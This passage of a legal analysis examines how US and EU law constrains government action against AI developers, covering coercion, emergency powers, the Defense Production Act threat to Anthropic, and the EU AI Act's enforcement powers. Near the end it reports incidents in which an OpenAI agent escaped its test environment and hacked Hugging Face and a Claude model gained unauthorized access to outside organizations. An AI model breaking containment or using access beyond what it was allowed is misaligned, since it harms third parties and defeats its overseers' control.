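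Because *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, a developer that proved coercion would still have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, or that officials wanted to punish its opinions. It would also have to be willing to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

### Flexibility or de facto licensing

The administration's supporters argue that informal cooperation suits a technology that changes every few months. The America First Policy Institute (2026) says the June order built on what companies were already doing, since OpenAI had a program for giving security teams early access. In its view, a standard process helps the government learn about new capabilities in time to protect critical infrastructure. Classified tests are harder for developers to train their models to pass, and a 30-day review delays a release much less than formal licensing probably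 would. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Critics answer that the result is de facto licensing, a nominally voluntary review that developers cannot in practice refuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the ban on Anthropic's models works as an implicit threat to every other developer. It also warns that secret rules make favoritism easy. Officials could, for example, give one political party's campaign early access to a model but not the other's. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as an involuntary preapproval system, and cites the Fable 5 ban and the GPT-5.6 release as confirmation.

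The two camps disagree less about whether the government should ever be able to stop a release. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and would let Congress give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that applies equally to all frontier developers.

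The critics are right about the secrecy. Protecting test questions is a good reason to classify them, but not to classify the definition of a covered model, the deadline for a decision or the name of the official who makes it. The government would lose little flexibility by publishing those. A formal permit system would probably need safeguards like those in *Freedman*, at least if a court treated a model as speech. Under the present arrangement, officials can delay a release without setting a deadline, giving reasons or considering a milder request.

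## Emergency powers and judicial deference

The government acted against Anthropic in 2026 under ordinary procurement and export control statutes. A president who declares a national emergency gains further powers, and government lawyers often ask judges to be more lenient while a crisis lasts. There are three views of what an emergency changes:

- It enlarges the state's power, so officials may do things they could not do in normal times.
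- It lowers the standard of review, so judges accept weaker reasons for the same action.
- It changes only the facts, so judges apply the usual test to a more dangerous situation.

In the hypothetical power-grid example, the developer needed eight weeks to start verifying its customers. If an attack were already under way, a judge who thinks the emergency changes the facts but not the legal standard would allow a withdrawal for those eight weeks, then expect the government to switch to verification. A judge who applies a lower standard might never ask about verification. If the emergency itself expanded the state's power, the government might not need a statute authorizing the withdrawal.

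The Supreme Court seemed to choose the last of the three views in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), when it upheld a Minnesota law that let homeowners postpone foreclosure during the Depression. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that an emergency "does not create power" but "may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power". The Court upheld the law partly because the relief was temporary. Later cases have not followed this view consistently.

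### Youngstown and presidential power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave the government a way to requisition property, but government lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." The majority did not accept that the need for speed could replace legal authority.

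Judges now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. His power is then at its greatest, and a challenger has to show that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on events.
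3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. He can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him alone, and he usually loses.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other procedures for such disputes. He also suspected that the framers left a general emergency power out of the Constitution because emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

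An order to give the military priority access to an AI model would probably fall into the first category, since the Defense Production Act allows the president to set priorities. An order to withdraw a model from American users, based only on the president's role as commander in chief, would fall into the second category at best. Under *Youngstown*, therefore, an emergency does not automatically enlarge the president's power, but Congress can pass statutes that enlarge it in emergencies, and has passed many.

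*Youngstown* also helps a developer less if the president claims to be acting under a statute, because exceeding a statute is not in itself unconstitutional under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), as Anthropic found in California.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The most important emergency statute for businesses is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and can then block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president could use IEEPA to stop an American developer from selling to customers in China, but it would be a poor basis for stopping sales to a school in Ohio.

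IEEPA does not let the president regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover material in any format. The exemption lists films, publications and news feeds among its examples, and excludes information already subject to certain export controls.

#### The 2020 TikTok rulings

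President Trump tried to use IEEPA against TikTok in August 2020, nearly four years before Congress passed its own law. The Commerce Department ordered app stores to stop offering the app and planned to ban hosting and other services later. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions, not videos. Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the app store ban hours before it took effect, because its purpose and effect were to stop people from sharing information across borders. A month later Judge Wendy Beetlestone, in Pennsylvania, blocked the wider restrictions at the request of three TikTok creators.

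Judge Nichols accepted that China posed a serious security threat, but he found the evidence "less substantial" on whether TikTok itself posed one and whether a ban was the only effective response. In December he found that the Commerce Department had probably acted arbitrarily by failing to consider obvious alternatives. President Biden revoked the order in 2021, so no appeals court decided the question.

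The government lost in 2020 and won in *TikTok v. Garland*, though its security concern was much the same in 2020 and 2024. Congress had authorized the measure by the time of *Garland*, and that authorization mattered more than whether a president had declared an emergency.

It is unclear whether the exemption protects AI models. A chatbot's answers are text and images, much like the examples in the statute. But in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), which concerned a chemical engineer who had offered his software to Iranian businesses, the Third Circuit deferred to the Treasury and upheld its rule exempting only material "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks, so the answer may not qualify. Model weights already exist when someone downloads them, so they would satisfy the rule more easily, although a judge might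 regard them as software rather than information. Judges also have less reason to defer to the Treasury's interpretation since *Loper Bright*. The exemption limits only IEEPA, so it did not apply to the Commerce Department's export control order in June 2026.

#### The 2026 tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court reviewed tariffs that President Trump had imposed on imports from most of the world after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. The government relied on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" importation, but six justices held that this did not include a power to tax imports. Tariffs are a form of taxation, which the Constitution gives to Congress, and IEEPA's long list of powers does not mention them. The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine also refused to relax it for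 emergency statutes. The Court did not decide whether the emergencies were genuine.

The ruling is a strong precedent against finding new powers in an old emergency statute. It would help a developer if a president used IEEPA to charge foreign customers for using a model, but much less if the president banned the developer from serving them, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in dissent that, under the ruling, a president could block a country's imports completely but not impose even a small tariff on them. A court that asks only whether a statute grants a power can therefore take away a milder measure and leave the government with a harsher one.

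### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Four days after the tariff ruling, Secretary Hegseth threatened to use a different statute, the Defense Production Act, against Anthropic. The Act lets the president set priorities for industry without identifying a foreign threat or declaring an emergency. According to the undisputed account in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on February 24 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable", but that the Department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to sabotage. He then threatened Anthropic with either a designation or an order under the Act.

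Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that helping officials "extort American companies" was not why Congress passed the Act (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). The government never issued the order, so no court ruled on it.

#### What the Act allows

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two kinds of power in the section of the Act that Hegseth probably had in mind. The president can require a company to fill defense orders before other orders, which agencies do regularly. He can also require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. In 2023, President Biden used a separate part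 of the Act to make AI companies report information.

The strength of the government's case would depend on what it demanded. If it wanted the existing model without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, it could argue that only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could answer that it has never offered Claude for unrestricted use, so the government would be demanding a new product. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms, but the Department can override this. Rozenshtein thinks the broad language on allocation slightly favors the government in this dispute. The California record supports that view, because the two disputed restrictions were only contract terms.

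Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to justify. A retrained model looks like a new product, and Congress did not clearly require companies to make products they do not ordinarily make. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The government would have a better legal basis under the Defense Production Act than the FBI had, because the FBI relied on a statute that only fills gaps in courts' procedures. But the government would also have to answer the objection that forced retraining is compelled speech.

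The Act has only a weak necessity test. Most orders require only that the president "deems" them necessary or appropriate. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the military's needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. This requirement probably would not protect Anthropic, because the military can use a copy of Claude without taking it away from anyone else. The requirement might matter if the government took over a large share of a developer's computing power.

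Hegseth's remark about other vendors would have seriously weakened the government's case under a real necessity test. If another company could do the work without objection, compelling Anthropic was not the least restrictive way to get it done.

#### Essential supplier or security risk

The two threats were difficult to reconcile, because an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to the military, while a designation treated Anthropic as too dangerous to be a supplier. The Northern District of California cited this as evidence that officials did not genuinely fear sabotage.

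A government can reasonably distrust a supplier it depends on. If the danger was only that Anthropic might withhold Claude from certain lawful uses, officials could have responded either by compelling supply or by switching to another company. The D.C. Circuit later accepted a similar risk under § 4713. But the March memorandum described a different danger, that Anthropic might deliberately disable or corrupt Claude during a war. Officials who believed this would not want to force the company to keep building models for soldiers. The contradiction between compelling supply and excluding the company therefore weakens the § 3252 designation, which depended on the risk of sabotage, more than the § 4713 exclusion.

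Rozenshtein also noted that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. A company that willfully disobeys an order under the Act commits a crime, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply with any such order under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order within days.

### Jacobson to Cuomo

The main authority for a lower standard of review in emergencies is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak, the city of Cambridge required adults to be vaccinated, and Henning Jacobson, a pastor, was fined five dollars for refusing. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, saying that judges should set aside a public health measure only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to its purpose or plainly invaded rights. It also said that it was not the courts' role to decide which of two methods would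 protect the public better, a comparison that a necessity test requires them to make.

In 2020, many judges relied on *Jacobson* to uphold emergency COVID-19 restrictions. That May, the Supreme Court refused 5–4 to block California's limits on church attendance. Chief Justice John Roberts cited *Jacobson* and wrote that elected officials should have broad latitude when the science is uncertain.

The Court changed direction in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* in November 2020, after Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined. New York's governor had limited religious services to 10 people in areas with the worst outbreaks and to 25 in the next-worst areas, while many businesses in those areas had no such limit. Five justices applied strict scrutiny because the rules treated religion less favorably. They accepted that slowing the disease was a compelling interest but found the limits much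 tighter than necessary. There had been no known outbreaks at the churches and synagogues that sued. Nearly all of the affected Catholic churches could hold at least 500 people, and the state could have tied attendance to the size of the building.

Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a concurrence that *Jacobson* had never created a special rule for emergencies. The Court decided the case before the modern levels of scrutiny existed, and applied roughly what judges now call rational basis review to a modest burden. The dissenting justices thought that judges were second-guessing medical experts during a deadly pandemic. Their objection has some force, because the majority could not know whether 100 people in a large church would be safe. But the state had not explained why a limit of 10 made sense for both a chapel and a cathedral, and that question required little medical expertise to answer.

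*Cuomo* supports the view that an emergency changes only the facts to which courts apply the usual legal test. A developer could cite it to show that judges can consider milder measures during a crisis, but only if strict scrutiny already applies for some other reason, such as a restriction on the content of speech. The case also helps developers challenge short-lived orders. The governor had relaxed the limits for these congregations before the Court ruled, but the majority still granted an injunction because he could reimpose them at any time.

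### Deference when the government cites national security

Judges have continued to defer more to the government on national security than on public health. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry from several mostly Muslim countries, despite the president's earlier calls to ban Muslims. It asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to a legitimate security aim. In the same opinion, the Court disowned *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), which had upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Officials had claimed the removal was a military necessity, and government lawyers did not tell the justices that the government's own intelligence reports contradicted this.

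*Hawaii* conflicts with the Court's refusal to accept a contrived explanation in the 2019 census case. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* tries to reconcile them. It recommends strong deference for operational judgments, such as whether the military should use Claude in classified systems, and closer review when the government imposes a legal sanction. In that closer review, the judge would ask whether the sanction fits the risk the statute addresses and whether the record supports the official explanation.

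This approach is sensible because it has judges compare documents, which they are good at, and leaves military predictions to officials. It works well for the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, which had no plausible operational purpose. It is less helpful for the § 4713 exclusion, which a judge could reasonably put in either group. Keeping Claude out of contractors' military systems is an operational decision, but the formal finding behind it also damages the company's reputation and business.

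### The April 8 stay order

The D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the exclusion shows how a conflict can affect a case without changing the legal test. The three judges applied the ordinary factors for a stay and did not hold that the war gave the Department additional power, but they counted the conflict as a reason suspending the exclusion would harm the public.

The judges treated nearly all of Anthropic's injuries as financial. They reasoned that a hearing would be valuable to the company only as a way to keep profitable contracts, and that the company had not shown the government was deterring it from speaking during the lawsuit. They were unsure how large the losses were. Some evidence suggested that refusing the Pentagon had helped the business, since Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the app store. But the losses could be significant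 if other agencies also removed Claude.

In the government's favor, the judges cited the conflict itself, the Department's reliance on Anthropic for updates, the two parties' recent disagreement over what the usage policy allowed, and the collapse of trust between them. Amodei had publicly called some of the Department's statements "just straight up lies".

The judges were right to be cautious about ordering a military to rely on software it did not trust, but they overlooked some important points. The Department already planned to keep using Claude for months while replacing it, and the judges did not explain how much a stay would have added to the risk. They also did not consider a partial stay, such as one covering only systems with no role in combat. A hearing can help a company contest a damaging label as well as save its contracts. In August, the Northern District of California considered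 the effect on speech beyond Anthropic, citing a brief in which 38 people working on AI said the government's actions were discouraging professional debate.

Former civilian heads of the military services, retired senior officers and former national security officials also had relevant expertise, and they had filed briefs supporting Anthropic. They lacked current intelligence, which is a good reason to prefer the Department's assessment of the conflict, but they could judge whether a designation was a normal way to handle a contractor dispute.

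The D.C. Circuit left most of the legal questions open. It did not decide what counts as a supply chain risk or an urgent national security interest. It told both sides to address whether the Department had yet taken any reviewable action, and whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The government had suggested that the statute did not allow the court to grant a stay, but the judges did not need to decide that. If the government is right, a company excluded under § 4713 cannot get interim relief from the only court that can hear its case.

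The court partly compensated Anthropic by speeding up the case, but the exclusion stayed in force for another 170 days before it ruled. Deference at the interim stage can therefore matter as much to a developer as deference in the final judgment.

### Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government depart from many of its obligations during a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". Under this rule, a government can depart from the rights most relevant to a developer, free expression and property, but not from certain other protections, including the ban on torture.

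Article 15 combines two of the three views. A valid declaration enlarges the government's power by allowing measures that would otherwise violate the Convention, but each measure still has to pass a demanding necessity test.

After the September 11 attacks, Britain passed a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them. In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the government by eight votes to one. Most of the judges accepted the government's assessment that there was an emergency. But they found that the detentions were not strictly required, because the government had not detained British suspects who posed a similar threat. The foreign suspects were also free to leave for any country that would take them, which was inconsistent with treating them as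 too dangerous to release. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009. It also said that a state need not wait for a disaster before declaring an emergency, which could matter if experts warned of an AI-assisted attack.

In *Bank Mellat*, the British judges deferred on how serious the danger was but looked closely at whether the measure matched it. American judges could do the same in AI cases. A court may be unable to check secret intelligence about who is misusing a model, but it can ask, as the British judges did, why the government singled out one company.

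Governments often do not need Article 15, because the Convention already allows proportionate limits on speech and property. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly all of the 47 member states imposed severe restrictions, but only about ten formally invoked Article 15, because ordinary proportionality was flexible enough for the rest.

### Time limits and review

The regimes differ greatly in how long the government's power lasts and who has to reconsider it.

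| Source of power | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it | Congress is supposed to consider ending it every six months; courts can review agencies' orders |
| Defense Production Act | Most powers expire unless Congress renews them, but individual orders have no fixed limit | A company can ask for an exception and appeal within the Commerce Department; courts can review agencies' orders |
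| Section 4713 exclusion | None for the exclusion itself | The agency head must review it every year; the company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit |
| Presidential power without a statute | None | Courts, using *Youngstown* |
| Article 15 | Only as long as the situation strictly requires | The state must inform the Council of Europe; national courts and the European Court of Human Rights can review the measures |

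The one-year limit on IEEPA emergencies has not been very effective. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so in practice opponents need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

The Defense Production Act's expiry date is a more serious limit because the powers lapse if Congress does nothing. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses. One began in October 1990 and lasted through the Gulf War, and the other was in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority status during a lapse but can still carry out existing ones.

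Congress then extended the Act to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A bill described in the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would add another five years. In October the president announced a plan to use the Act to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*), which suggests that at least some of the expiring powers were still available.

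None of these deadlines would help a developer that loses its customers in a few weeks. The 30-day limit on emergency shutdowns in the mining law upheld in *Hodel* would be more useful.

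## Proportionality in European Union law and the AI Act

In the European Union, a company can challenge an official measure as harsher than necessary, whichever statute the official used. It does not first have to show that the measure restricts speech, as an AI developer in the United States usually would have to. The challenge is easy to raise but can still fail, because European judges apply proportionality strictly in some fields and very leniently in others.

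### The Treaty and the Charter

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took proportionality from national legal traditions, above all Germany's, long before the treaties mentioned it. In *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), a German trading company forfeited a deposit because it exported less maize meal than its licence required. It argued that exporters could report what they had shipped instead. The Court upheld the deposit because such reports would not have given officials reliable information about the market.

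Four provisions now matter most to an AI developer:

- **Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union** says that EU action must not "exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties".
- **Article 16 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights** recognizes the freedom to conduct a business.
- **Article 52(1) of the Charter** allows limits on Charter rights only if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a genuine public objective or the rights of others.
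- **Article 41 of the Charter** entitles a person or company to a hearing before an EU institution takes an individual measure against it, as well as access to its file and reasons for the decision.

Article 52(1) largely overlaps with the four-step test, but it also protects the "essence" of a right, which no public benefit can outweigh.

Article 16 gives relatively weak protection to the freedom to conduct a business. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster with exclusive football rights objected to a rule that let its rivals show short news clips almost for free. The Court of Justice upheld the rule and said that public authorities may interfere with business freedom in many ways. A developer would therefore do better to invoke freedom of expression or property as well, if the facts allow it. Article 41, which includes the right to be heard, binds only EU institutions, but national authorities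 must respect a similar right when they apply EU law.

### How strictly courts apply the principle

The standard proportionality formula comes from *Fedesa* (1990). The EU had banned certain hormones for fattening livestock. Makers and sellers of veterinary medicines argued that the ban would create a black market and that information and advice could calm consumers' fears at much lower cost. The Court of Justice agreed that officials must choose "the least onerous" of the suitable measures available. But it added that legislators have wide discretion in farm policy, so judges should strike down their choice only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The Court upheld the ban, even though it caused some companies substantial losses.

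Under *Fedesa*, legislators must choose the least restrictive suitable measure, but a court will intervene only if they have made an obvious mistake.

#### Precaution under uncertainty

*Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) is more relevant to AI because it concerned a danger that scientists did not yet understand. Farmers were adding antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster, and some scientists feared that this would breed resistant bacteria that could infect people. In 1998 the EU withdrew its authorization for four of the antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health.

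The court that now hears most companies' challenges to EU decisions, the General Court, upheld the ban. It relied on the precautionary principle, under which officials may act against a risk before anyone has proved how serious it is. The court attached several conditions:

- Officials need a scientific risk assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allow.
- They may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or insist on a risk of zero.
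- They may depart from their expert committee's advice, but they must explain why, using evidence of comparable scientific weight.

Pfizer lost because the evidence was incomplete but real, and because farmers could raise animals without growth promoters.

Under *Pfizer*, an EU regulator could restrict a model if tests showed that it substantially helped people attack computer networks, even if nobody had yet used it that way, but not merely because of general worry about more capable models. Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic contained no risk assessment, so a similar EU decision would have been vulnerable to challenge. But a regulator with good test results could have fixed that defect by adding a few pages of risk assessment, and *Pfizer* would then have favored the regulator.

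#### Stricter review

Judges look more closely at serious interference with personal rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telecommunications companies store records of nearly everyone's calls and locations. It held that the intrusion on privacy was so serious that the legislature had little discretion, and that the law went beyond what was strictly necessary.

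EU courts also examine the evidence more closely when officials act against a single company. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), which concerned a blocked merger between packaging companies, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic predictions. But it held that judges must still check that the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it supports the conclusion.

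This applies even to security measures. The General Court annulled the EU's asset freeze on Bank Mellat in 2013, five months before the UK Supreme Court ruled against the Treasury, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2016. *France v People's Mojahedin* (2011) involved the same Iranian group that had won in the D.C. Circuit. The Court of Justice accepted that officials may freeze assets without warning the first time, since the owner could otherwise move them. But the EU had kept the group on its list because of new evidence that it had not first shown to the group. Surprise no longer served a purpose at that stage, so the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the listing.

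A Commission decision against one AI model would combine features of these cases. Judges would probably defer to the Commission on how dangerous the model was, as in *Pfizer*, but check the facts and the procedure more carefully.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission five kinds of power over "providers", the Act's term for developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market. The current text is in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* on the Commission's website. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm.

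| Power | Trigger | Proportionality wording | Developer's chance to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission wants to assess compliance | Additional information must be "necessary"; a request for the scientific panel must be "necessary and proportionate" | Optional dialogue beforehand |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | None in the article | Optional dialogue beforehand |
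| Compliance or mitigation measures (Article 93) | A developer must still meet certain basic duties, or an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | "Necessary and appropriate" | Optional dialogue, plus a hearing under Article 94 |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | None specified | "Necessary and appropriate" | Optional dialogue, plus a hearing under Article 94 |
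| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, including refusal of any of the above | The Commission must consider proportionality, and the fine must be "proportionate" | Preliminary findings and a right to reply |

**Information requests.** The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, the information it wants and the deadline. This duty may constrain the Commission in practice. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), a competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a demand for a very large amount of information because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely for the company to judge whether the questions were necessary.

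**Evaluations.** The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on, up to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had asked for "necessary and proportionate" instead and objected that a developer could not contest the terms before complying. The difference in wording may not matter much in court, since Article 5(4) of the Treaty requires proportionality whether or not the regulation repeats it. The lack of a way to object before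 complying is more serious, because a court cannot undo an inspection of secret weights.

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer take compliance measures, implement mitigations, or restrict or withdraw a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The article does not require the Commission to try these measures in the order listed. The Commission needs an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern before it can request mitigation, but Article 93 sets no such condition for the harshest measure, withdrawing the model from the market.

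The Commission could argue that it needs this flexibility because a dangerous model might spread before evaluators finish. A developer could answer that a withdrawal is not "necessary" if mitigation would be enough, and that the Commission cannot know whether mitigation would be enough without something like an evaluation. The developer's reading fits the Treaty better, at least when there is no emergency. It would make Article 93 similar to the less-intrusive-measures finding in § 3252 and § 4713, except that the Commission would not have to send legislators an explanation.

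A developer can also propose a milder measure itself. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission could handle an offer like Anthropic's promise of a better classifier for Fable 5 this way, with a published decision instead of a private negotiation.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft rules had allowed only 14 days. The developer can also see the documents cited in the findings, but only its outside lawyers and experts may see the unredacted file.

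The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can reduce one simply because it is too high. American judges could not do this for the livestock dealer in *Butz v. Glover*. EU judges can also raise a fine, which makes a weak appeal risky. This power does not extend to withdrawals, which a judge can annul if they are unlawful but cannot replace with a milder measure.

### Hearings and urgent action

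*Article 94* of the AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models a hearing on measures other than fines. It does this by applying Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which governs product safety and compliance, to providers of these models. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes this as a safeguard for cases where the AI Act's own procedural rights do not go far enough.

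Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for any measure and to give the company at least ten working days to respond before taking it. If the measure is too urgent to wait, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Ten working days is less than half the 30 days in § 4713, but the duty to review afterwards is valuable because the authority has to reconsider the measure even if the company never sues.

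The market surveillance regulation also has a necessity rule. Under Article 19, authorities must withdraw or recall a product that presents a serious risk if "there is no other effective means available" to eliminate the risk, or prohibit its sale. They must judge whether a risk is serious by assessing how severe the hazard is and how likely it is to occur. These provisions apply to AI systems, such as a chatbot application, but Article 94 of the AI Act does not extend Article 19 to the underlying models.

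The Commission's implementing regulation also lets it act more quickly against models. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the law. The Commission therefore could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

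The interim power has two weaknesses. First, Article 5(3) sets no time limit on an order, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires interim measures against online platforms to last for a specified period. Second, the AI Act itself never mentions interim measures against models. It authorizes the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", and a developer could argue that a power to ban a model is neither. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already contains the power to restrict a model and that Article 18 already implies that officials may act urgently. That reply is reasonable, but no court has yet had to rule on the question.

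### What changed in July 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing Articles 91 to 94 or 101. The amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. With some exceptions, the Office now also supervises AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. ChatGPT and the Claude application appear to be such systems.

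The new Articles 75a to 75d give the Office strong powers over these systems, including powers to inspect offices, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. The safeguards are more explicit than those for models. The Office must explain in its preliminary findings which measures it is considering. If it thinks a company's proposed commitments would not work, it must reject them in a reasoned decision, explaining why at least one milder measure is inadequate. Article 93 does not require this for models.

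National courts and the Court of Justice share the review of inspections. If national law requires a warrant, a national judge checks that the coercive measures are "neither arbitrary nor excessive", but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision, and its review may come after the inspectors have taken the documents.

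Since a chatbot and its model are legally separate, the Commission may be able to choose between these procedures. A developer would have somewhat better protection against a ban on its application than against a ban on the underlying model, although the model ban would usually hurt it more.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. On its help page about the change, the Commission called technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and said it may use formal powers if those discussions are not sufficient.

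The Commission sent the first formal requests in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about protecting models from theft by people or by AI, giving outside evaluators access, and monitoring how customers use a model after its release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Some developers got no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

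#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The most important requests concern incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A Claude model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

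The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment. It also asked whether the incidents affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. Some of the questions came from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

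So far the Commission has taken roughly the steps a necessity test would suggest. It talked to the companies, asked for documents, and made formal demands only when it found the documents inadequate. But an information request burdens a developer much less than a withdrawal, so these inquiries are weak evidence of how the Commission would behave if it thought a model was immediately dangerous.

### The research exemption

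A proportionate measure is still unlawful if the Commission has no power to take it, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes the accompanying recital, which adds that the developer must comply once it puts the model on the market.

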